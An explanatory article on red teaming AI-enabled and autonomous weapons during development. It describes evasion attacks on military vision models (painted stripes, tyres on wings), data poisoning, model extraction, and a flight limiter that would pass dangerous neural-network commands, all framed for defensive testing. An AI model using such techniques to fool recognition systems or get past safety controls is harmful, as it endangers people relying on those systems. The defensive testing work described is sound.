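# Red teaming of autonomous weapons and defence AI systems during development

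## What is tested, and what red teaming means in defence

Red teaming means attacking one's own plan, organisation or machine, with permission and as an opponent would, to find its weaknesses before a real opponent does. Armed forces have used it for decades on their troops, submarines and computer networks. They now also use it on systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that picks out targets in video, aircraft that fly themselves and weapons that choose what to strike. When red teaming is done during development, engineers can still change the design in response.

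In a simple case from the war in Ukraine, Russian forces were painting military trucks in zebra stripes by June 2026 to confuse the AI on Ukrainian drones. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* compares the patterns with the "dazzle" camouflage of the First World War. In the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), Todd Humphreys explains that the paint might work because striped trucks are unlikely to appear in a model's training images, so the model may not recognise one.

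Developers train a recognition model on part of a large collection of labelled pictures, then count how many of the trucks in the remaining pictures it finds. If it finds 95 in 100, that score holds for trucks that look like those in the collection. If the collection has no striped trucks, the score would be 95 whether stripes defeat the model completely or make no difference.

Humphreys gives a reason to expect missed trucks, which is weaker evidence than a count of them, but testimony from the US military supports that expectation. Russian crews had earlier laid tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as saying in 2024 that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" recognising a plane. Neither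 trick requires access to the model or any skill with computers.

### AI-enabled systems, autonomous systems and autonomous weapons

The drones that hunt these trucks are AI-enabled systems. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the US Department of Defense's rulebook for independent testing of such equipment, applies the term to any system, software or tool that runs wholly or partly on AI. (The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) AI may spot the trucks, but the Radionavigation Laboratory points out that remote human operators still fly the drones.

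An autonomous system has the authority to decide and act without human intervention. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes a case study of one such system, an uncrewed aircraft that engineers prepared for test flights under the control of a neural network, a type of learned model.

An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Israel's Harpy, a flying munition, fits this definition. After launch, it circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives on a radar that no operator has selected. The Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can override it. A weapon that strikes only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous.

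Autonomy and AI are therefore separate properties. Harpy finds its targets by their radio emissions and needs no learned image model, while a drone with a very good learned model may have no authority to act. For this reason, the Department of Defense's guidebook advises testers to measure an AI component by itself first, with figures such as accuracy, and then test it inside the complete system to see whether the mission succeeds. It compares this with an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test as a subsystem and then in the air. The amount of autonomy can also change during a task. In the guidebook's example, a ground vehicle drives itself on clear roads but stops when it detects a construction crew and calls a remote operator to steer it through, so testers have to examine the handover as well as the driving.

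Neither the guidebook nor the manual covers some military AI, such as a staff tool that uses a language model to draft target lists. The guidebook leaves out decision aids that do not physically act, and the Department of Defense excludes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and generative AI from its manual until test procedures for them mature. The department does, however, have a separate guidebook on the developmental testing of AI-enabled systems.

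### How the meaning of red teaming shifted

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red teaming" to Cold War wargames in which some of the US military's own people played the enemy. Red stood for the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy. Such teams became a regular part of training. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board, a panel of advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, listed standing opposing forces at Army training centres, at Nellis Air Force Base and at two Navy sites.

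Other red teams examined equipment instead of training troops. In the early 1970s the US Navy set up a programme to look for ways the Soviet Union could endanger US ballistic missile submarines. Its members reasoned from physics and operational feasibility rather than trying to imitate Soviet thinking. The programme was still running three decades later. The board attributed this partly to money and good people, and partly to the team's access to the details of the submarines, its freedom to criticise, and the support of a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order corrections.

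The Countermeasures Hands-On Program, a US missile defence scheme, came closer to red teaming a weapon under development. It began after a 1992 study raised concern that US missile defence was neglecting simple countermeasures. For each mission, the organisers gave a problem to about six young officers and civilian officials with recent engineering degrees, and told them nothing classified about the defence. The participants used commercial software, standard machine tools and ordinary electronics. They completed more than a dozen missions, often built the countermeasures they had designed, and in several cases saw them work in flight tests. The Defense Science Board could not tell whether the program had much effect on missile defence. It recommended close contact between red teams and the engineers they challenge, but noted that the missile defence organisations had found this difficult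 to achieve and sustain.

The Defense Science Board used "red team" broadly in 2003, for devil's advocates and independent reviewers as well as stand-in enemies. Computer security gave the term a narrower meaning. The board's *The Cyber Operations Readiness Triad (CORT)* (2001) had already distinguished red teaming from vulnerability assessments and evaluations. A cyber red team breaks into a real network and tries to achieve what an enemy would want to achieve there. Because this can do real damage, the US military requires its cyber red teams to be certified by the National Security Agency before they operate on its networks.

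Makers of generative AI then adopted the term and broadened its meaning again. Gillespie and colleagues write that AI red teaming increasingly means deliberately provoking a model into wrong or undesirable answers. The tester may play a hostile user or a careless one. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and more than 2,000 volunteers attacked language models at the DEF CON hacking conference that year. Gillespie and colleagues note that the relation of this work to older practices such as penetration testing is still unsettled.

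The term's loose meaning is inconvenient for defence buyers. A contractor who reports that a targeting system has passed "AI red teaming" could mean that staff typed awkward questions into its interface, or that a trained team spent weeks trying to hide vehicles from it. The older meaning is the useful one in weapons testing: a group has the authority to act as an adversary against a system to expose its weaknesses.

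### Neighbouring kinds of test

Ordinary testing checks whether a system meets its requirements under the conditions its designers expect. A drone built to find trucks, for example, would be tested with normally painted trucks, on the types of road and in the types of weather listed in its requirements.

Robustness testing examines a system under a wider range of conditions. One technique in the Department of Defense guidebook, automatic domain randomisation, uses software to vary the lighting, weather, terrain and sensor noise in a simulation far beyond what a person could set up by hand. This finds many faults, but the variation is undirected. A program that randomly varies weather and light will never produce a striped truck unless someone has included paint schemes among the things it varies.

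Red teaming shares the aim of adversarial testing, in which testers choose inputs or conditions to make the system fail. Developers can do adversarial testing themselves. It becomes red teaming when a separate group plays the enemy, pursuing the enemy's goals with some freedom to choose the means. The department's guidebook recommends adversarial testing during development and discusses dedicated red teams in a passage on systems already in service. The department says testing should continue after fielding because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many serious failures are very rare. These are good reasons to red team after fielding as well, but not to delay red teaming until then.

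Penetration testing is an attempt to get into a computer system through flaws in its software, settings or network. A red team may do the same as one step in a larger attack. The difference matters a good deal for AI systems. The Russian painters never touched the drone's software, so even a perfect result in a penetration test would not have shown how the drone responded to painted stripes.

Safety analysis looks for ways in which a system can cause harm with no enemy present. Analysts of the neural-network aircraft used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which starts from the losses that people want to avoid, maps who or what controls what, and then looks for commands that could be unsafe because they are missing, wrong, given at the wrong moment or held for the wrong length of time. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the analysts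 found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. They judged the protection against dangerous manoeuvres inadequate and the handover between human and machine ambiguous in some cases. An enemy could try to trigger an ambiguous handover, so a red team would do well to read such an analysis before it starts work.

### Who runs the tests

Developmental testing takes place during design and building, to find faults and guide the engineers. The contractor does much of it, and government developmental testers, who are independent of the contractor, run their own tests. The programme office, which manages the contract, budget and schedule, coordinates the two.

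Operational testing puts a system in the hands of typical users under realistic conditions, and informs decisions on production and fielding. An operational test agency runs it, independently of the programme office. For AI, the Department of Defense's manual also requires a set of test data that the developers never see and that shares no item with the data they used. The set must contain examples unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs. This directly addresses the problem of an uninformative score of 95, provided that whoever assembles the set thinks to include what an enemy might do.

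Survivability testing examines whether a system keeps working under attack, including cyber and electronic attack. In the United States it belongs to live fire testing, which specialist organisations carry out. For AI systems the manual requires it to include several forms of attack on the model:

- **Evasion** alters what a model perceives so that it gives a wrong output. Zebra stripes are an example.
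- **Data poisoning** corrupts the data for training, validation or testing, so that a model learns the wrong thing or appears to.
- **Interrogation** means querying a model to obtain information from it.
- **Extraction**, as security researchers use the word, goes further and recovers the model itself, or facts about its training data, through such queries.

The manual's glossary defines the last of these, extraction, as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, which is an everyday use of AI and not an attack. A programme office that followed this definition could claim to have met the requirement without testing for theft of the model.

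The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees these bodies. It reviews and approves the operational and live fire test plans of programmes on its oversight list, and decides on exceptions to the manual for those programmes. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing. Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

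The contractor knows the model best but also has the most to gain from a good result. The independent agency knows less about the model and depends on others for access. The manual requires the programme manager to secure the training data and model specifications for the testers, but the Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that vendors may call key data proprietary and refuse to hand it over. How thoroughly a red team can test a system may therefore depend on contract terms agreed years earlier.

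These offices and titles are American. Fifty-eight states, including the United Kingdom, France and Japan, have endorsed a 2023 declaration that military AI should undergo appropriate and rigorous testing throughout its life. Russia, China and India have not endorsed it. The declaration leaves each state to decide who does the testing.

### When no operator is watching

In *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila*, a report in the Croatian newspaper *Jutarnji list*, Novak (2026) writes that many people doubt the stripes on Russian trucks will work, because human operators still take part in the key decisions. A person who sees a zebra-striped truck on a screen may find it odd, but will still recognise it as a truck. Without that person, the weapon would act on the model's mistake.

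A human operator catches some of a model's errors better than others. If a model sorts through hours of video and the operator looks only at what it marks, the operator won't see a truck that the model misses. A supervisor who steps in only when an alarm sounds will also miss the truck, because an undetected truck sets off no alarm. People are more useful against the opposite error, when the model marks a bus as a target and someone looks before firing.

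In the guidebook's section on exploitable vulnerabilities, the Department of Defense lists four challenges for testers. One is the absence of an operator, which removes the human "sanity check" on the system's information. The other three make this loss more serious.

One is dependence on datalinks, the radio connections that carry information to and from the system. An enemy can disrupt a link, block it or feed it false information. A system can detect that a link has gone dead and fall back on safe behaviour. False information is worse, because the system may keep working normally towards the wrong goal, and only a human who knew the area might have objected.

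Another weakness listed in the guidebook is that small but clever changes to an input can easily disrupt or deceive machine learning components. According to the research organisation RAND, an attacker usually analyses a neural network's parameters and calculates a series of changes that will cause a misclassification. In a 2018 example, a vision model classified a 3D-printed turtle with a special pattern as a rifle, though most people would see a turtle. A test plan that took the guidebook's phrase literally would cover this kind of attack but omit the tyres and zebra stripes that Russian forces have actually used, because those changes are neither small nor calculated.

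The remaining challenge for testers is to establish whether a system with nobody aboard or at the controls can diagnose an attack and limit the damage on its own. The department concedes that few proven techniques exist for this. It expects the most difficulty where a model has learned from limited or synthetic data, where the system has few backups and where no human monitors it. It warns that a system may look effective in early, tightly controlled tests of its parts and then prove ineffective in realistic conditions.

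Retraining is a partial remedy for the stripes. The AI experts in Chapple's report expect any vivid pattern to work only briefly, presumably because the other side can photograph the trucks and retrain its models. US policy on autonomous weapons already requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a system's algorithms on new input data, but this helps only after somebody has noticed that the drones are missing trucks.

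## Deciding what the red team will attack

A red team never has time to attack everything, and AI makes this problem worse. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. A model's outputs are hard to predict, and small changes in the input can alter them. A vision model may contain hundreds of millions of parameters, learned numbers that people generally can't interpret. Developers also change these systems often, so a result from one version may not hold for the next.

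Planners rank weaknesses by their effect on the mission and spend the test time on the worst. This is a mission-based risk assessment, and the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) requires US survivability testers to carry one out. The testers break the mission and the system into parts, study the threats and consult the people who will build, use, maintain and defend the system. They then list attack scenarios and recommend fixes and tests. In briefing slides, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation argues that testers can't easily work out the risk to a mission by adding up the results of tests of single requirements, because the risk depends on how the system interacts with everything around it.

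Suppose an army is developing a small uncrewed ground vehicle to scout ahead of its troops. The scout has a camera, a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) and a datalink to a human operator. A learned model searches the camera images for enemy vehicles, and the driving software uses the lidar to avoid obstacles.

### The mission and the losses that matter

Planners start with a specific mission, because a fault that ruins one mission may not matter in another. The *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026), published by the US Department of War (the newer name for the Department of Defense), gives the example of a fictional drone unit. The unit has to watch a camp for 24 hours in case a wanted leader visits, while an opposing team tries to stop it from getting useful video of him. It has only two working aircraft, which take turns over the camp, and needs 18 hours to return one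 to service after a breakdown. An attacker who grounded one aircraft with a false fault warning would break the continuous watch.

The scout's mission is to drive three kilometres up a forest road before dawn and report any vehicles it finds. If it reports none, an infantry platoon follows. The planners list four losses:

- The platoon drives into enemy vehicles that the scout missed.
- The scout runs somebody over.
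- The enemy captures the scout and the model inside it.
- The platoon sets off late.

The missed vehicles are the worst of these, because a false report that the road is clear would make the platoon advance less cautiously than it would have without a scout.

### From losses to unsafe commands

A red team needs more than a list of losses to decide what to attack. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the safety method that analysts used on the neural-network aircraft, helps with that decision. Leveson and Thomas (2018) divide it into four steps in the *STPA Handbook*.

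The analysts start by defining the losses and the dangerous states that could lead to them. For the scout, one dangerous state is that the platoon believes the road is clear when it isn't. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of commands and feedback. The operator commands the scout's software, the software commands the motors, and pictures and warnings return over the datalink. The software also sends the platoon a signal to advance.

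In the third step, the analysts ask when giving, withholding or mistiming each command would be dangerous. For example, the signal to advance is dangerous if a truck is round the bend. Last, the analysts look for reasons the controller might give the signal anyway. The camera model might miss the truck, or a poor link might deliver an old signal so late that the platoon acts on it as if it were new. A red team can use these reasons as a list of failures to try to cause.

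The method can find hazards even when every part works as designed. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, give the example of an uncrewed aircraft that abandons a landing when it is short of fuel. Its software infers a strong crosswind from the aircraft's sideways slip at altitude and has no measurement of the wind at the landing site. The operator has a report that the wind on the ground is acceptable, expects the aircraft to land, and so doesn't order it to. An enemy who could distort the slip measurement might be able to cause the same accident.

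Bowers and Thomas also applied STPA to a real aircraft, the XQ-58A, before neural networks first flew it in July 2023. The networks had been trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, in a separate programme from the one that developed the aircraft. The aircraft's computer cut back any command above a fixed limit, and switched the network off if the aircraft went outside its speed or altitude bounds. The network could also switch itself off, as could a remote pilot.

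Bowers and Thomas assumed that the network "could do anything at any time" and asked whether these protections would cope. They found that the limiter checked the size of each command separately, so it would let through dangerous combinations of commands that were each within limits. It also kept no record of earlier commands and could not stop a series that swung back and forth ever more widely. The remote pilot could see that "autonomy mode" was on, but this did not always mean that the network was in control. In their abstract, which appears in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, they describe confusion over who was flying as potentially catastrophic. A scripted manoeuvre meant to hand the aircraft safely back to the pilot introduced further risks.

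The 50 extra issues and 49 procedure changes from the analysis are good evidence that the mandatory reviews had left gaps. Nobody estimated how likely each issue was to cause an accident, so the number of accidents the changes prevented is unknown. The Department of Defense notes that STPA does not itself produce probabilities, and that the quality of the results varies widely with the participants' skill. Because the design was already fixed, the analysts had to settle for what they call "band-aids" for some issues, and they recommend doing the analysis during design instead. The work took three sessions totalling eleven days, including some training.

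### The attack surface

Planners next map the attack surface, which is all the points where an enemy could influence the system. For ordinary electronics, this includes radio links, network connections, software, hardware, maintenance laptops, USB ports, suppliers and the people who handle the equipment. For AI, the Department of Defense also tells testers to consider the data, the model and the sensors.

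During the mission, an enemy can influence the scout's camera with anything in its view, put obstacles in front of the lidar or interfere with the datalink. Planners who thought only about the forest road would miss attacks the enemy could have made months earlier, through the firm that labels the training pictures or the laptop that mechanics use to load new software.

They also have to decide what to leave out. The drone example includes the aircraft and its ground station, excludes air traffic control and assumes that all the satellite links work. These limits keep the job manageable, but the assessment then can't show what happens when a satellite link fails. The example also rules out jamming, even though its background story mentions recent jamming. That may be reasonable in an exercise about cyber attacks, but for the scout, which reports by radio, it would exclude one of the most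 likely attacks.

### The adversary

Planners describe the adversary by aims, skill, access and budget. The adversary could be a state, an armed group, criminals or a single person. Its aims affect the choice of attack as much as its means do. An enemy who wants to stop the scout today can jam its radio without caring who notices. An enemy who wants to learn the scout's routes will stay hidden, and might prefer to cause a malfunction that mechanics mistake for ordinary wear.

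The Department of Defense's table-top guide advises attackers to consider the simplest methods that would work before elaborate ones. This is sound advice, because an enemy has no reason to spend two years corrupting a model it can defeat with a coat of paint. When intelligence or time is short, the department also allows planners to assume an enemy with a state's resources, basic knowledge of the system and access to its suppliers. This assumption can make the ranking of attacks less useful, because almost every attack looks likely if the enemy can do almost anything, which doesn't help planners choose between them.

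The scout's planners assume the attacker is a local militia that wants to ambush the platoon. The militia has a workshop, some cheap jammers and plenty of paint. It has never seen the model and has no contacts among the suppliers.

### What the red team may know

How much to tell the red team about a system and how much to assume the enemy knows are separate decisions. A red team can study every detail of the scout's model to design an attack that a militia could carry out with paint.

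A team with full knowledge has the model's parameters, the training data and the design documents. Under the Department of Defense's manual on AI systems, testers are to work with the programme manager to write this access into contracts, so that they can check the developer's performance figures. A red team can use the same material to calculate where the model is weakest instead of searching by trial and error. It can also trace a failure to its cause, which the engineers need to know. The results show how much damage is possible, but not how hard it would be for an outsider to find the same weakness. A team focused on parameters may also overlook crude tricks, such as placing a tyre on an aircraft's wing.

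If the team knows nothing about the inside of the system, it works from what an enemy could observe from outside. The team learns how long it takes to develop a usable attack and whether the defenders notice the attempts. A successful attack is hard to dismiss as the product of inside information. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, because the team may have only weeks to develop an attack and a real enemy could have years.

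Partial knowledge lies between these cases. The team might know the make of camera and the general type of model, for example, and build a substitute to practise on. It can then test whether an attack that fools the substitute also fools the real model. The result depends heavily on what information the planners withheld. If the attack fails, the real model may be robust, or the substitute may have been a poor copy.

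The US Department of Defense advises giving attackers in table-top exercises the full system documentation, but it also says the detail should match what the imagined enemy could obtain. Planners can do both in sequence. During development, it makes sense to start with full knowledge, find the worst weaknesses while engineers can still fix them, and then repeat the attacks with less information to see which still work. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has tried different levels of access in its SABER programme.

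### Scoring four attack paths

An attack path is a route from something the enemy can reach to a loss that matters. The usual method scores each path from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for mission effect, then plots it on a five-by-five grid. Likelihood combines the cost of the attack with its chance of success. In the table-top guide's sample scale, a delay of less than five minutes scores 1 for effect and a delay of more than two and a half hours scores 5. Programmes can set their own criteria.

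For the scout, a score of 5 means the platoon drives into an ambush, 4 means it sets off an hour late, and 3 means it sets off half an hour late. The table multiplies the two scores, which is cruder than the grid but easier to follow. The table gives one ranking for the militia as first described and another for a militia that has captured a working scout and found somebody who can run its model. All the numbers are invented.

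| Attack path | Mission effect | Likelihood, model unknown | Score | Likelihood, scout captured | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming the datalink | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Obstacles that stop the scout | 3 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Painted vehicles that the camera model misses | 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| Corrupted training pictures | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The red team tests jamming first while the model is unknown, because the militia already owns jammers and a scout that can't transmit has to drive back to report. Obstacles are just as easy to use, but the operator can steer round them. Painted patterns could lead to an ambush, though the militia would have to guess which pattern works. Corrupted training images could be equally serious, but the militia has no access to them.

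The captured scout changes only one likelihood. The militia can now test paint patterns on the model before the ambush, so paint rises from third place to first. The capture doesn't help the militia tamper with the training pictures, because the developers collected and labelled those long ago, but a contact at the labelling firm could raise the score for that attack from 5 to 20.

If the red team can run trials of only two paths, with the original militia as the adversary it would test the jamming and the obstacles and leave the camera model unattacked. That choice would assume that the enemy will never capture a scout, which is hard to justify for a vehicle whose job is to go first.

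The scores also have faults. Paint has a likelihood of 2 only because it may not work; the militia is almost certain to try it, since it costs so little. Multiplication also gives corrupted training pictures a score of 5, the same as a trivial delay that happens on every mission. With a grid, planners can decide how seriously to treat each square, and so separate an unlikely disaster from a frequent nuisance.

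Planners should also show the scores to people who know the equipment. An operator might point out that the scout has a second radio, which would lower the score for jamming, or that the second radio never works in forests.

### Rules of engagement

The planners then decide what the red team may do and when it must stop. The Department of Defense requires that test tools do no unintended harm to the system, unless the plan provides for a destructive test. In cyber tests, it also wants the team to be free to explore within the limits of safety, the law and the test plan. The team needs this freedom because the planners' ranking of attack paths is partly guesswork, and a team confined to the top two paths can't discover that the third was scored wrongly.

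For the scout, the rules might allow jamming only on a test range and on agreed frequencies. A safety officer would carry a separate stop switch. The team would corrupt only a copy of the training pictures, so that a poisoned model could never end up in a vehicle that troops will use. If some testers are cooperating with the engineers while others play the enemy, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (Department of War, 2026) directs planners to keep the two groups from interfering with each other. For example, an engineer who restarts the scout to check a setting might erase the traces of an attack.

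A system's design can restrict a test as much as the rules do. On the XQ-58A, engineers could not easily change the speed and altitude bounds at which the aircraft switched the network off. Bowers and Thomas found that testers could therefore try the switch-off only by flying to the real bounds. With adjustable bounds, testers could have triggered it at a safe height and speed. Partly for this reason, Bowers and Thomas recommend involving testers early in the design work.

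Every prohibition leaves some attack untested. If the range is too close to an airport for jamming, banning it is right, but the planners should record the datalink as untested against jamming so that nobody later assumes it passed.

### When the assumed enemy is the wrong one

The main objection to this planning is that it depends on assumptions about how an adversary will behave. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense accepts that these assumptions may not match real threats, which may make adversarial tests less effective.

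Intelligence can correct some of the guesses. Agencies need early notice and details of the system's hardware, software versions, connections and purpose, because an analyst who doesn't know how the scout works can't tell which reports are relevant. In the table-top guide, the department warns that general briefings may not be very useful, since they won't cover an enemy's future cyber capabilities. It therefore wants planners to focus more on what an enemy could attack than on what analysts believe a particular enemy is attacking now. Intelligence on camouflage has the same limitation, since an assessment written in 2024 could have included the tyres placed on Russian aircraft and still have missed the stripes that later appeared on trucks.

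Using several red teams also reduces the risk, because people with different backgrounds make different assumptions. The young engineers of the Countermeasures Hands-On Program, working without classified information, were less likely to repeat the designers' assumptions. Extra teams cost money, but planners can also read reports by red teams that have attacked similar equipment. The department is working towards a shared library of past attacks that leaves out details identifying particular systems. The library should save time, but programmes that rely on it instead of inventing their own attacks will all prepare for the same ones and miss the same weaknesses.

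The Department of Defense also requires planners to update the assessment at each acquisition decision and throughout the system's service, and to check it against data from live tests. These updates work well when someone has noticed a change in the enemy's methods, but they help less when the new attack exploits a part of the design that is no longer practical to change.

Planners can also rely less on guessing correctly. When they lack details of a specific threat, the department lets them use a family of threats instead. For the scout, "vehicles that look unlike the training pictures" would cover stripes, tyres and patterns that nobody has tried yet. Planners can use STPA without assuming a particular enemy. The XQ-58A's limiter would have passed a dangerous combination of commands whether the cause was an attack or a badly trained network. STPA doesn't rank what it finds, so planners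 still have to score the attack paths. They would do better to score them against several plausible enemies than to argue over which one is right. A path that scores highly against all of them is a safe choice for early testing. For the scout, that path is jamming, which scores 16 whether or not the militia has captured a vehicle.

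## Scheduling adversarial tests across development

Jamming also suits early testing because it doesn't require a finished scout. In the programme's second month, the red team can take the planned radio into a forest, switch on a jammer and measure how far the signal still carries. Tests with painted trucks have to wait until the developers have trained a model, which could be a year later.

A test also has to finish before the decision it might change. If the red team finds that the scout's camera sits too low to see over roadside scrub, that finding is much more useful before the contractor orders the mast than after. Planners can therefore list each decision and its date, then work back to the last day on which a test could still influence it.

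### The dates that US rules fix

US policy on autonomous weapons, which dates from November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), fixes two of these decisions. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires three senior officials to approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. In the largest programmes, formal development starts at Milestone B, when officials commit to engineering a product. In others, it starts after the preliminary design review, in which officials examine an outline design.

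Before formal development, the officials check that the programme has plans to test the weapon under realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions". Before fielding, they check that the tests have covered those conditions and have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour. A weapon can therefore enter formal development before anyone has attacked it in a test, and its sensors and computer may have been chosen years before the officials review it again.

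Laboratory work comes before either review. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes early prototypes and field experiments. That gives researchers room to try things, but a design that began as an experiment often becomes the product. However, the directive counts any operational use as fielding, so a service can't avoid the review by calling a weapon a prototype.

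Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews, including semi-autonomous weapons and some operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises this waiver as a loophole, and cites a department spokesperson's reported statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review.

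The waiver covers only the senior reviews. The duty to test against "adaptive adversaries" is in a separate part of the Department of Defense's directive and applies however a service buys the weapon. A programme with a waiver must still run the tests, but the three officials no longer have to look at the results, which is a weakness.

None of this applies to the scout, because the directive does not cover unarmed vehicles. The directive would apply if the army mounted a gun on the scout, and the senior reviews would also be required if the gun could select its own targets.

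The scout comes under the manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems. That manual supplements Instruction 5000.98, the Department of Defense's general policy for operational and live fire testing, which covers matters such as test plans, readiness reviews and reports. The manual sets few dates of its own, but it requires testing to keep pace with the development of the AI model and to continue after the system enters service.

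The manual's wording affects when attacks happen. Tests of the model alone "may include" tracking how it performs under attack during training, whereas survivability tests "must" include evasion, data poisoning and the other attacks on AI. A programme that does only what the manual requires could finish training its model before anyone attacks it.

The rules for weapons are also due to change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new text seems to have become public by early December, so outsiders can still plan only from the 2023 version. A weapon that takes five years to develop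 could now fall under several versions of the policy between its two reviews.

### Reinforcement learning and generative AI

The December 2024 manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled, because test procedures are most mature there. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI".

The manual's rules about data help to explain the exclusion. The Department of Defense keeps separate sets of examples for training a model, for adjusting it, for measurement by both developers and independent testers, and for measurement by the testers alone. This is straightforward for a model that processes camera images, since the testers can check that no picture appears in more than one set. A model trained by reinforcement learning learns from data generated as it acts, usually in a simulator, so there may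 be no labelled collection to divide. A red team would need to attack the simulator's assumptions instead, for example by flying the system in winds that the simulator never produced. A commercial language model is trained on so much text that testers may be unable to show that a question was not in its training data.

The gap matters because militaries already have both kinds of AI. Reinforcement learning produced the networks that flew the XQ-58A. If a weapon used such a network, Directive 3000.09 would still require rigorous testing against an enemy who adapts. But the programme would lack the manual's instructions for that testing, which cover the withheld data, the list of attacks and the contract terms that give testers access. The directive would not cover an unarmed vehicle either, so only the general rules on testing would apply.

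The manual's scope can also exclude part of a machine. If the scout's developers used reinforcement learning for its driving software, the manual would cover the camera model but not the driving software. The exclusion is also inconsistent, since the manual includes guidance on allowing for hallucinations, the false or nonsensical output typical of generative models. It makes sense to follow the manual for every part of a mixed system and record where its procedures don't fit.

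The White House memorandum may help to close the gap. It orders the department and the intelligence agencies to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. But that order mentions neither reinforcement learning nor generative AI, and some of the methods may remain classified. The memorandum also gives officials 120 days to change buying procedures so that the most advanced models from several vendors reach users quickly. Most of those models are generative, so the department is speeding up purchases in an area that its manual left for later. The department has said it will update the manual, so anyone starting a programme now should check for a newer edition.

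### Rules and proposals elsewhere

Britain bases its rules on the level of risk instead of the type of weapon. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, covers AI across defence and calls for more senior approval as the ethical risk rises. It would apply to a British scout whether or not the scout was armed. NATO's revised AI strategy, also from 2024, aims for a shared approach to testing among the allies, but each member still decides when to test its own weapons.

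*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) proposes organising the work around capabilities, such as avoiding obstacles or recognising faces. The note, written for an international commission that the Dutch government set up, argues that "autonomous weapons" is a poor category for regulation because developers can add autonomy to almost any weapon. It adds that an unarmed system can also contribute to unintended deaths, as the scout would if it wrongly reported a clear road.

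Conn and colleagues propose that developers keep a record for every autonomous capability in a system. It would list the capability's intended uses, programming techniques and known risks, and the internal and external parts it depends on. It would also list what people should watch for during design, procurement, testing, user training and deployment, and who is responsible. Their example is a weapon that recognises people by their faces or movements. In the procurement entry, they warn that the requirements under negotiation may differ from those at the design stage, and that the resulting changes could introduce vulnerabilities. In the testing entry, they ask whether the system could cope with disguise, camouflage and decoys.

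This is a good way to keep track of responsibility. Conn and colleagues compare it with aviation, where investigators review an aircraft's whole life because the main failure may have happened long before the crash. It sets no dates and doesn't specify who should play the enemy, so it isn't a test schedule. It also has no separate stage for updates after deployment, although developers are supposed to review the record throughout the system's life. It could still be useful to a red team. If the scout ignores a striped truck, the record should show who approved the training pictures and what they knew about the gaps in them.

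### Before there is a model to attack

At the concept stage, a few members of the red team attack the idea for the system in a table-top exercise with engineers and future users. The exercise produces the ranked attack paths and the list of unsafe commands, which help officials decide what to require. For example, a separate requirement to find vehicles under unusual paint, netting or loose objects gives later testers grounds to fail a scout that does well only on ordinary trucks. The exercise might also lead to a rule that any "road clear" signal expires after 30 seconds, so that a delayed one can't send the platoon forward.

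If the system is a weapon, this is also the time to find out which reviews it needs. A service can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a panel of officials set up under Directive 3000.09, whether a design requires senior approval.

Testers and lawyers next examine the draft contract, checking what the contractor could refuse to provide for each planned test. They give the programme manager a list of the rights the contract lacks, and the manager decides whether to sign or negotiate further.

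During data collection, the red team tests whether someone could tamper with the pictures unnoticed. Suppose the labelling firm has delivered 20,000 pictures. The team takes a copy, changes 200 of the labels from "truck" to "no vehicle" and gives it to the people who check the data. If they find 150, the team can trace how the other 50 got through. The manager can then decide whether to accept the real pictures for training or tighten the checks first. The Department of Defense also wants each collection to have a data card, which records where the data came from and how people labelled it. The red team can use the card to identify which firms and staff an enemy might approach.

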